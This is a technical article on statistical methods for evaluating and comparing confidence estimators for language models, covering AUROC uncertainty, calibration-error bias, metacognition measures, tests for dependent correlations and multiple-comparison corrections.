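A model gets 27 of 30 answers right, and an estimator's AUROC is 0.80. A common approximation for the standard error, the Hanley–McNeil formula, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}$$

where A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of right answers and n₀ the number of wrong ones. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random right answers both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one right answer beats two wrong ones.

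The standard error is 0.11, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.58 to just above 1. This interval may be too narrow, because the approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume skewed scores. Swapping the roles of right and wrong answers raises the standard error to 0.16, and it would be about 0.14 if the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread. A permutation test on the nearest possible AUROC, 65/81, gives p = 0.10.

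The small number of wrong answers is the limiting factor. The formula gives 0.09 for a thousand right answers and three wrong ones, compared with 0.08 for just 15 of each.

The Brier score uses every answer, and its standard error is calculated like that of any average. But in the ten-answer example, the difficulty estimator's score of 0.21 has a standard error of 0.08, so the difference from the constant's 0.24 is not evidence that the estimator is better.

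Small samples also push calibration error upwards. Suppose an estimator is perfectly calibrated and its 30 confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With ten bins, each bin holds three answers, whose accuracy can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so it nearly always differs from their average confidence. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel across bins. The measured calibration error averages about 0.19, although the true value is zero. With five bins it averages 0.13, and with one bin 0.06.

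The same thing happened to the difficulty estimator. Its confidences were within 0.04 of the sampled accuracies, but its calibration error was 0.37, higher than the very overconfident checker's. The error would have been 0.19 with five bins and zero with one.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and it was smaller with bins that held equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width. The measure can also be too low, because overconfidence and underconfidence within one bin cancel. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out that the overestimate may differ from model to model, so comparing models does not necessarily remove the bias.

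*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias, tested how sample size affects measured calibration error by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from 771 test items. The average error fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 underestimates the variation between fresh sets of 500, which would be about 0.013, because subsets of 500 out of 771 share most of their items. Small samples inflated the average error only slightly here, as expected for a model whose true calibration error is large.

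Calibration error can depend on the choice of bins even when there are many questions. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. With ten bins, the calibration error for the same answers and confidences was 0.082 when the bins had equal width and 0.051 when they had equal numbers of answers.

### What research on human confidence found

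Psychologists have faced the same choice of measures for decades. In a typical experiment, a person makes many small decisions and rates their confidence in each, and the researcher measures how well the ratings separate right decisions from wrong ones. Katyal and Fleming (2024) recount the history in *The future of metacognition research*. Early studies used Pearson's coefficient, which the field calls phi, and Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Both change when a person tends to give higher or lower ratings overall, or when the task gets easier. AUROC does not depend on the overall level of the ratings, but it still changes with task difficulty.

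Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, using six large public datasets. To test their precision, he spoiled a small share of trials by lowering confidence by one point if the decision was right and raising it by one point if it was wrong. A good measure should then show a drop that is large compared with its ordinary fluctuation between batches of trials.

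| Trials per batch | Average drop after spoiling 2% of trials, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 1.04 |

The drop grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so with 30 trials it would be about 0.27. Sixteen of the 17 measures, including phi, gamma and AUROC, did not differ significantly in precision, and the other was less precise. Researchers with a small question set therefore can't expect to gain much precision by switching between these measures.

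Rahnev also correlated each measure's values on odd trials with its values on even trials, across people. The correlation averaged 0.86 with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. He recommends at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for studying differences between people. Comparing several models is closer to studying differences between people.

The measures differed much more in how task difficulty affected them. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, phi rose by 1.34 standard deviations on average, AUROC by 2.29 and gamma by 2.95.

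### Why accuracy affects AUROC

Signal detection theory, a standard model of simple decisions, explains the rise. Suppose a person has to decide which of two signals they saw. On each trial, their impression is a number drawn from one of two normal curves with the same spread, one for each signal. They choose the signal whose curve has the nearer centre, and their confidence is the distance from their impression to the midpoint between the centres. The distance between the centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"), and the task is easier when d′ is larger.

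Confidence here uses all the evidence there is, so this person judges their own decisions as well as possible. Their AUROC still depends on the task:

| d′ | Accuracy | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

If two models have correlations of 0.66 and 0.90, the whole gap could come from the difference in their accuracy. Spearman's coefficient adds a second distortion, since its maximum possible value also changes with accuracy. The problem arises when comparing models or question sets. It doesn't affect the ranking of two estimators that score the same answers, because accuracy is the same for both.

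The usual correction asks what d′ a perfect judge of their own decisions would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. That value is meta-d′, and dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A model with 93% accuracy has a d′ of 3. If its AUROC is 0.80, its meta-d′ is about 2 and its M-ratio about 0.67, so its confidence uses only part of the available evidence. A model with 69% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.66 has an M-ratio of 1. (In practice, software fits meta-d′ to the full pattern of ratings.)

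Rahnev found that this correction mostly works. The M-ratio fell by 0.18 standard deviations from the hardest condition to the easiest, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d′ instead of dividing by it produced a larger overcorrection of 0.58 standard deviations. He still considers the M-ratio a good default, but each person's value varied from day to day, with a reliability of only 0.42 even at 400 trials a day.

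His datasets also differ from a mathematics contest because they all involve perceptual tasks with two options. He excluded people whose accuracy was below 60% or above 95%, because their scores can be unstable. This rule would exclude a model that gets 29 of 30 questions right.

### The M-ratio on language models

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the correction to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The method requires tasks with two options, so the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

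The M-ratios ran from 0.65 to 0.90. Over the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with d′, so much of its variation followed task performance. In one comparison, the correction reversed the order:

| Model and task | d′ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

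DeepSeek's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones, which matters to someone using the answers. Mistral makes better use of the weaker evidence it has, which matters more to someone studying how models judge their own answers.

Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences, and even then the 95% interval for Mistral's M-ratio on the deleted-word task ran from 0.58 to 0.81. If the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, 30 sentences would give an interval about 18 times as wide, or roughly ±2. Plausible values lie mostly between 0 and 1, so an estimate that imprecise would be useless.

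The M-ratio also doesn't suit contest problems, because the model doesn't choose between two options and so there is no d′ in the original sense. Dai and Wang nevertheless report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 for six models on four-option questions, school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions. They calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers had confidence above some threshold, so the ratio compares the same confidence scores at two thresholds. If those scores were normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, the ratio would be 1 for every model, however good or bad its confidence was.

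They advise asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, and this advice doesn't depend on the ratio. The quantity they call meta-d′ still measures discrimination at a threshold, and it was higher on the shorter scale for all seven models in that test. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 1.84 to 1.92.

An earlier version of Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) used the M-ratio on open factual questions. Cacioli withdrew that analysis because the ratios mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or among wrong ones. The July 2026 version instead uses a measure from information theory, which calculates how much knowing the confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. This measure doesn't assume normal distributions or require questions with two options. It is biased upwards in small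 samples, so Cacioli subtracts the average value obtained from shuffled data.

On two sets of factual questions, the new measure ranked four open-weight models in exactly the same order as AUROC, so it added little there. The results also differ from those on perceptual tasks. Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy on one set, 63%, and the lowest AUROC, 0.76. The base version of Llama-3 had the lowest accuracy, 48%, and the highest AUROC, 0.85. A correction that expects AUROC to rise with accuracy could therefore mislead on open questions. (These figures come from corrected labels. A faulty grader had understated Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and inflated its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.86.)

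Cacioli reports that the information measure perfectly predicted how four models ranked by the accuracy they gained from answering only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. With four models, a perfect match in rank has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.08. The gain also depends on the model's original accuracy, because a model that is already right more often has less room to improve. The base Llama-3 gained 26 points, the most of the four, and its instruction-tuned version gained 24. But the tuned version achieved 59% of the gain possible if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, compared with 55% for the base version.

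## How can two confidence estimators be compared on the same questions?

Showing that one confidence estimator tracks accuracy better than another requires a direct test of the difference between their correlations, because each correlation's own p-value only compares it with zero. For example, suppose that on the same 30 questions, estimator A's confidence correlates with accuracy at 0.55 (p = 0.002) and estimator B's at 0.35 (p = 0.06). Only A's correlation is significant at the 0.05 level, but if the two sets of confidences correlate at 0.6 with each other, a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.18, so these results don't establish that A is better.

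The mistake is common. The blog post *the difference* (2005) reports it in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. A later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), shows that two results can have very different p-values without differing significantly from each other. A result with p = 0.2 lies 1.28 standard errors from zero, and one with p = 0.005 lies 2.81. If they come from two separate studies of equal precision, the standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of each result, so the difference is only 1.08 standard errors from zero (p = 0.28).

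García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives a published example in which the grades of 73 programming students correlated at −0.22 with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (p = .03) and at −0.13 on the left (not significant). The difference between the two correlations was not significant (p = .461).

### Williams' test

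A's and B's coefficients are dependent correlations, because they come from the same questions and share a variable, accuracy. Williams' test, from 1959, is the usual test for a difference between two such correlations. Let r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> be the estimators' Pearson correlations with accuracy, r̄ the average of the two, and r<sub>AB</sub> the correlation between the estimators' confidences. Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, give the formula, which can be written as

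$$t=(r_A-r_B)\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{AB})}{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\bar r^2(1-r_{AB})^3}}$$

$$K=1-r_A^2-r_B^2-r_{AB}^2+2r_Ar_Br_{AB}$$

The p-value comes from Student's t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. In the example, K is 0.446. Under the root, the numerator is 29 × 1.6 = 46.4 and the denominator is 0.958 + 0.013 = 0.971, so t = 0.20 × √(46.4/0.971) = 1.38.

The result depends heavily on r<sub>AB</sub>, which papers seldom report. With r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> still at 0.55 and 0.35, the test gives:

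| Correlation between A and B | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 1.38 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 3.03 | 0.005 |

Subtracting B's standardised confidence from A's on each question gives a difference that is positive where A is relatively more confident than B. The gap r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> equals the correlation of this difference with accuracy, multiplied by √(2(1 − r<sub>AB</sub>)). When r<sub>AB</sub> is 0.6, a gap of 0.20 means the difference has a correlation of only 0.22 with accuracy. When r<sub>AB</sub> is 0.9, the estimators disagree much less, so the same gap requires the difference to track accuracy more consistently, with a correlation of 0.45.

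If 0.55, 0.35 and 0.6 were the true values, a test on 30 questions would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Reaching 80% power would take about 120 questions, but only about 30 if the estimators correlated with each other at 0.9 instead of 0.6. It is therefore easier to show that a small change to an estimator helps than that one kind of estimator beats another. For the same reason, Graham and Baldwin warn against ranking methods by how many rivals they significantly outperform, because this unfairly favors methods that resemble many of their rivals.

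Researchers need to reverse the sign of any uncertainty score before comparing it with a confidence score. García-Pérez gives an example with 100 observations and correlations of −0.22 and 0.17 with the target. These correlations differ significantly (p = .018), but reversing one variable's sign raises p to .658 because the associations are about equally strong.

García-Pérez also simulated ten tests for this problem, with 20 to 200 observations and 500,000 repetitions per setting. Five had unacceptable false alarm rates on normal data. The other five had nearly identical power, and Williams' test was the most accurate of them. None of the tests was reliable for every kind of non-normal data. The false alarm rate rose sharply when the variables were strongly skewed, and rose further with more data. Accuracy on a contest set is often strongly skewed, so the resampling methods below are safer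 there.

### Why overlapping intervals do not settle the comparison

The common shortcut of checking whether the two estimators' 95% intervals overlap ignores r<sub>AB</sub>, the correlation between the estimators. The intervals are 0.24 to 0.76 for A and −0.01 to 0.63 for B. They stay the same when r<sub>AB</sub> rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the p-value for the difference falls from 0.18 to 0.005.

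Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test of a difference, even for independent studies. If two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the difference has a p-value of about 0.006. So a lack of overlap is usually good evidence of a difference between positively correlated estimators, but overlap doesn't show that they perform equally well.

An interval for the difference itself avoids the problem. A method by Zou calculates it from the two separate intervals and r<sub>AB</sub>. In the example, it gives −0.09 to 0.51 when r<sub>AB</sub> is 0.6, and 0.05 to 0.40 when r<sub>AB</sub> is 0.9. The first interval is more informative than "p = 0.18" because it shows that A could be slightly worse than B or much better. García-Pérez found Zou's method somewhat less accurate than Williams' test in small samples when the two variables correlate strongly.

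The free R package *cocor* computes both. It can also test whether a difference exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 0.1. The package offers all ten of the tests that García-Pérez compared, including the unreliable ones, so a paper should name the test it used. Of 27 psychology papers from 2023 that used the package for this kind of comparison, ten did not name the test.

### The paired bootstrap

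The bootstrap for a single coefficient also works for the difference between two, and it works equally well with Pearson's coefficient, Spearman's or AUROC. Each question's row now holds A's confidence, B's confidence and the accuracy. Each resample gives one difference between A's coefficient and B's, both computed on the same drawn rows. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval.

Keeping the rows intact makes the comparison paired. If a draw contains many questions that suit both estimators, both coefficients rise together and the difference hardly changes. Resampling separately for A and B would lose this benefit.

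The method assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the kind of question the claim is about. It also needs enough questions to show how the difference can vary, which a small set may not provide.

The ten answers from the previous section show the problem. Six were right. The "checker", which tested the answer, had an AUROC of 1.00, and the "difficulty" estimator, which looked only at the question, had 0.75. Because the checker separates right from wrong answers perfectly, its AUROC is 1 in every resample where AUROC is defined. The difference between the two AUROCs is therefore never negative in the resamples, although it easily could be on ten new answers. The difference is exactly zero in about 13% of resamples, so the interval starts at 0.

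### The paired permutation test

The permutation test in an earlier section shuffled accuracy among the questions, which breaks the link between confidence and accuracy. That would be wrong here, because both estimators may well track accuracy. What the null hypothesis rules out is a difference between them, so the test swaps their scores instead:

1. Convert each estimator's confidences to standard scores, or to ranks for Spearman's coefficient and AUROC, so that swapping doesn't mix two scales.
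2. For each question, toss a coin, and on heads exchange A's score with B's.
3. Recompute both coefficients and their difference.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of differences at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With ten questions, there are only 1,024 patterns of swaps, so we can count them all for the checker and the difficulty estimator. Of these, 252 give an AUROC difference of at least 0.25 in either direction, so p is 0.25. When each AUROC is tested separately against 0.5, the checker's is significant (p = 0.01) and the difficulty estimator's is not (p = 0.26). Those two p-values don't justify concluding that the checker is better, because the direct comparison found no significant difference.

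In a permutation test that swaps the two estimators' ranks question by question, only questions on which they disagree affect the result. Suppose accuracy differs on all ten questions, A ranks them perfectly, and B does the same except that it reverses the middle four. Spearman's coefficient is 1 for A and 0.88 for B. Swapping ranks matters only on those four questions, so there are 16 distinct patterns. The observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so it can't be below 2/16, or 0.125. Williams' test on the same ranks gives t = 12.6 and a p-value of about 0.000005, because its formula treats A's perfect correlation as if it had been measured almost without error. Ten questions are far too few to justify that.

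The permutation test assumes that, if the null hypothesis is true, the two scores on any question are interchangeable, which is a stronger condition than equal correlations. An estimator that gives only two different scores is not interchangeable with one that gives finely graded scores, even if both correlate equally with accuracy. Converting to standard scores gives the two estimators the same mean and spread but not the same shape of distribution, so a small p-value could in principle reflect the difference in shape. The bootstrap doesn't need this assumption, so running both methods is worthwhile.

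### Lessons from research on translation and summarization

Researchers in machine translation and summarization have dealt with this problem for longer. They score texts with automatic metrics and correlate the scores with human ratings. Comparing two metrics this way is like comparing two confidence estimators, with human ratings in place of accuracy.

Graham and Baldwin introduced Williams' test to this field. They applied it to metrics from a 2012 competition, where each data point was a translation system. The share of metric pairs that differed significantly ranged from 3% for Czech-to-English to 82% for English-to-French. For Spanish-to-English, the metric with the highest correlation was not significantly better than the next four. That metric and another had the same Spearman coefficient, 0.965, but their Pearson coefficients were 0.971 and 0.881. Most of the Pearson gap came from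 the system with the lowest human score.

Later competitions named a metric a winner if no other metric significantly outperformed it. This rule produced nine joint winners for Chinese to English in 2017, according to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (Wei, 2019). The joint win doesn't show that the nine metrics are equally good, since the test may have lacked the power to separate them.

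More data helps a great deal. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, used Williams' test to compare language models' ratings of 1,056 stories with other automatic measures. With that many data points and correlations like those in the opening example, a gap of about 0.05 would be significant, compared with about 0.30 for 30 questions. (Several stories share a prompt, though, so they are not fully independent.)

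*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) develops bootstrap and permutation methods for these comparisons. Its data are tables with one row per summarization system and one column per source text, or "input". One dataset has 58 systems and 48 inputs, and the other two have 16 and 25 systems with 100 inputs each. Researchers can average each metric's scores and the human ratings for each system, then correlate the averages across systems.

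They tried resampling the systems, the inputs or both. To compare the resulting intervals, they split each dataset in half 1,000 times and checked how often the interval from one half contained the correlation in the other half. For the system averages, the results for one metric were:

| What the bootstrap resamples | 58 systems | 16 systems | 25 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58% | 70% | 68% |
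| Systems only | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues took 95% as the target and concluded that resampling both systems and inputs is best. That target is too high because the other half's correlation has sampling error of its own, so a correct 95% interval should contain it only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the three datasets, and resampling only the systems does fairly well. Resampling only the inputs is clearly inadequate by either standard, because it doesn't account for how much the correlation depends on which systems are in the dataset. Similarly, resampling only the questions can support a claim that one confidence estimator beats another on the models tested, but a claim about language models in general requires resampling the models too.

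The intervals were wide. For ROUGE-2, a standard metric based on shared word pairs, the interval for Kendall's coefficient ran from −0.09 to 0.84 on the dataset with 16 systems. Nearly all the metrics' intervals overlapped, but the permutation test showed that two newer metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, were significantly better than some of the others.

To measure power, Deutsch and colleagues compared a metric with a version of it known to be worse. The metric was ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, and the worse version used only a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected the difference most often. Williams' test almost never detected it, and the bootstrap almost never detected it for system averages.

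They attribute the weakness of Williams' test to low correlations. In a translation competition where the correlations averaged 0.9, 81 of 231 pairs of metrics differed significantly. After they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three pairs did. The formula shows the same effect for 30 questions and two estimators that correlate with each other at 0.9. If their correlations with accuracy are 0.95 and 0.90, t is 1.95, but if they are 0.35 and 0.30, t is only 0.62. Confidence estimators usually correlate with accuracy much less strongly than translation metrics do with human ratings, so small gaps between them are hard to detect.

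The permutation test's advantage may be partly artificial. It swapped the two metrics' scores separately for each summary, then averaged over 100 inputs. This makes each system's average nearly the same under both shuffled metrics, so the differences between the shuffled metrics are tiny and even a modest real difference looks large by comparison. A significant result is therefore good evidence that the metrics differ on these systems, but weaker evidence that they differ on new ones. With several answers per question, swapping confidences separately for each answer would be a similar mistake. Swapping all the scores for a question together avoids it.

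### Ding's audit of self-consistency

Ding tested agreement among a model's answers (self-consistency) on a much larger scale than most studies of confidence. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer science course each ran two setups on the same assigned questions, with 50 attempts per question. This produced 265,000 answers to 394 questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Spearman's coefficient between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark.

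The rows aren't independent, because each student contributed many of them and wrote their own prompts. Ding therefore drew students at random with replacement, then drew from each student's questions. Since students also shared questions, Ding repeated the main analyses by resampling questions instead.

Agreement worked less well for the larger model, gpt-4.1, than for gpt-4.1-mini. On GPQA the coefficients were 0.20 (interval 0.07 to 0.33) for gpt-4.1 and 0.35 (0.24 to 0.46) for gpt-4.1-mini. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, −0.31 to −0.03, excludes zero (p = 0.025). Ding gives the difference as −0.18, although the two coefficients are only 0.15 apart. Resampling questions gives −0.15, with an interval from −0.27 to −0.03. On AIME the difference was larger, and the intervals from both methods again excluded zero.

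The paired bootstrap still works for comparing two models if each row holds both models' results for a question. Williams' test would not apply here, because the models differ in both accuracy and confidence, so the two correlations share no variable.

In another comparison, whether the difference is statistically significant depends on the method. Asking gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step raised the GPQA coefficient from 0.26 to 0.38. The interval for the increase ran from −0.03 to 0.27 when Ding resampled students and from 0.02 to 0.24 when Ding resampled questions. A permutation test gave p = 0.025. Ding reasonably calls the effect borderline. The increase is less certain to hold for new students with new prompts than for new questions.

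Even the clearer finding disappears with fewer questions. Ding reran the comparison of gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 48 GPQA questions with a single fixed prompt. The coefficients were 0.35 and 0.41, and the interval for the difference ran from −0.37 to 0.26, which includes zero.

Ding also compared four confidence signals for gpt-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions:

| Signal | Questions with a score | Spearman with correctness | 95% interval |
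|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 |
| Probability of "True" | 50 | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 |
| Combination (average of ranks) | 50 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.55 |

Agreement and the combination are significantly above zero and the other two signals are not, so it would be easy to make the mistake described at the start of this section. Ding avoids it and, because the differences between the signals are small compared with the wide intervals, concludes that no signal dominates. But separate intervals can't establish that, and Ding reports no paired test between the signals.

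Williams' formula can roughly estimate the result of such a test. If agreement and the probability of "True" correlate at 0.6 with each other, the p-value for the difference between 0.31 and 0.19 is 0.34. Even if they correlate at 0.9, p is slightly above 0.05. So Ding's conclusion is very probably right for this pair, in the sense that 50 questions are too few to separate them. But the data are also compatible with a sizeable advantage for agreement.

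Stated confidence can't be compared directly with the other estimators, because Ding could extract a score for only 39 of the 50 questions, while agreement's 0.31 covers all 50. Stated confidence had the best risk-coverage area, 0.30 against 0.44 for agreement, but Ding warns that the 39 questions are a favourable subset. A paired comparison would at least recompute agreement on the same 39. The problem was worse on AIME, where only 3 of 50 questions had a usable stated confidence.

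### A difference between correlations as the main result

Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict their own accuracy, and they base their main conclusion on differences between correlations. They correlate the trained confidence, which is the shared variable, with accuracy and with output consistency, a measure of how strongly the model favours one option, right or wrong. They then subtract the second coefficient from the first to get Δr, which is positive if confidence follows accuracy more closely and negative if it follows consistency more closely.

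Averaged over models, Δr was −0.12 ± 0.01 on three sets of science and medical questions and 0.27 ± 0.06 on two sets of arithmetic questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that trained confidence tracks accuracy on questions close to the training data, and consistency elsewhere.

The figures after "±" are standard errors across the ten models, with each model's five training runs averaged first. Yax and colleagues report no interval based on resampling questions and no test of the difference for any single model. With test sets of about 1,200 to 12,000 questions, this matters little. For Qwen3.5-9B on 12,123 medical questions, the coefficients were 0.81 and 0.94. By the usual formula for normal data, the standard error of their difference is at most about 0.004, whatever the correlation between accuracy and consistency. With 30 questions, the standard error could be twenty times as large, and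 the same gap might be due to chance.

The choice of models and datasets is a more important source of uncertainty. Four of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, so the ten are not independent. The positive Δr also comes from a single kind of question, because the two arithmetic sets contain the same problems, with four or ten answer options, and their test questions are all easy multiplications. A standard error across models doesn't measure how Δr would vary across other subjects.

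The negative result is more robust than the positive result on arithmetic. It held when Yax and colleagues tested the models on datasets not used in training. It also held when they read confidence from the middle of the network instead of the end (Δr = −0.13 ± 0.01), whereas the same change reduced Δr on arithmetic from 0.27 to 0.02 ± 0.02.

The sizes of −0.12 and 0.27 are also hard to compare, because the largest possible Δr depends on how strongly accuracy and consistency correlate. The gap between two correlations that share a variable is at most √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the other two variables. If accuracy and consistency correlate at 0.98, Δr can't go beyond 0.20 in either direction, while at a correlation of 0.5 it could in principle reach 1. A model that rarely favours a wrong option has nearly the same accuracy and consistency on every question, so its Δr will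 be close to zero whichever of the two its confidence follows.

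## Which choices should be fixed in advance and reported?

Suppose a team tests ten confidence estimators on the same 30 questions, and the estimators are unrelated to accuracy and to one another. The chance that at least one correlation is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The highest of the ten coefficients will average about 0.28. If a paper reports only that estimator, readers cannot tell it from a useful one.

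Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated twelve kinds of p-hacking, or ways of turning a non-significant result into a significant one. Trying ten uncorrelated outcome variables produced false positives about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts. Swapping the predictor in a regression, the closest match to trying many estimators against one accuracy, raised the false positive rate about as much. The rate was lower when the variables were correlated, but larger samples did not reduce it.

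### Choices that change the result

Some choices raise the false alarm rate more than others. With roughly normal data, computing both Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients and reporting whichever is significant raises it only from 5% to about 6.5%, because the two usually agree. Testing all 30 questions and then the easier and harder halves separately raises it to between 11% and 12%. Trying three models with independent results raises it to 14%. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that trying twelve methods of removing outliers raised it to almost 30%.

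The way answers are marked can decide which estimator ranks highest. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, ranked 14 methods on question-answering datasets, first with labels from several language models acting as judges, then with whichever marking scheme suited each method best. With this change, the lowest token probability in the answer went from being among the top three methods in 13% of cases to 50%, and even the length of the answer rose from 31% to 56%. They propose computing the result separately under several judges and averaging it. Using four judges roughly halves its standard deviation. Even on contest problems with numerical answers, researchers can choose between the first answer, the majority answer and sampled accuracy.

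A software setting can have the same effect. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, compared five estimators by the area under a risk-coverage curve that shows accuracy instead of the error rate. An estimator with few distinct scores gives only a few points on the curve, and the software interpolates between them. Agreement over four answers ranked first, with an area of 0.808, when the points were joined by straight lines, but last, with 0.683, when they were joined by steps. Token probability, which rarely ties, scored 0.723 both ways.

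Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend connecting the points on the curve with steps rather than straight lines. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer is withheld, so drawing a straight line to that point gives the estimator credit for an improvement that no threshold can produce.

### Correcting for several tests

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and compares every p-value with the result. Holm's procedure, from 1979, sorts the p-values first. It compares the smallest of five with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. Suppose five estimators give these p-values:

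| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | Both |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.044 | Holm only |
| 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.045 | Holm only |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.0250 | 0.060 | Neither |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.0500 | 0.060 | Neither |

All five p-values are below 0.05 before correction. The fifth is also below its Holm threshold, but it isn't significant after correction because the procedure stops at the fourth.

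Bonferroni's and Holm's methods both keep the chance of any false positive at 5% or less, no matter how the tests are related. To see why Holm's does, suppose two of the five estimators are useless. When the procedure first reaches a useless one, both are still on the list, so the threshold is at most 0.05/2. The chance that either of them gets a p-value that low is at most 5%. Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so it is the better default for p-values. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one candidate rule passed Holm's test but not Bonferroni's, so the choice of method changed which rule the analysis selected.

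*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) explains how to adjust the p-values themselves. With 27 comparisons, the method multiplies the i-th smallest p-value by 28 − i, raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match, and caps everything at 1. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), a paper on another subject, has a table similar to the one above. It seems to skip the middle step, since its adjusted values fall from "< 0.007" to "< 0.003" down the list, but this doesn't change its conclusions.

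Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. With 30 questions, a Bonferroni correction for five tests raises the smallest significant correlation from 0.36 to 0.46 and lowers the power to detect a true correlation of 0.5 from 81% to 60%. Restoring the power takes about 1.5 times as many questions. For 40 comparisons between models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a factor of 2.11.

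These corrections are stricter than necessary when estimators are similar, but a permutation test can account for the similarity. The test shuffles the accuracies several thousand times, computes all five coefficients after each shuffle, and records the one farthest from zero. An estimator's adjusted p-value is the share of recorded coefficients that are at least as far from zero as its coefficient on the unshuffled data.

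Researchers also have to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of how models give way to users, applies Holm's correction to three groupings. One result is significant when the correction covers only the main hypotheses, but not when it covers every comparison in the paper. The researchers prefer the narrower grouping because repeating a test as a check shouldn't make the original finding harder to establish. That is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had chosen the grouping before seeing the p-values, as in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

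### When a separate question set is better

Correcting a p-value for multiple tests requires knowing how many tests were run, and a team that rewrote its confidence prompt twenty times while watching the results can't say. The correction also leaves the coefficient of the best-scoring estimator inflated. The team can avoid both problems by experimenting freely on one set of questions, picking a single estimator, and testing only that one on new questions.

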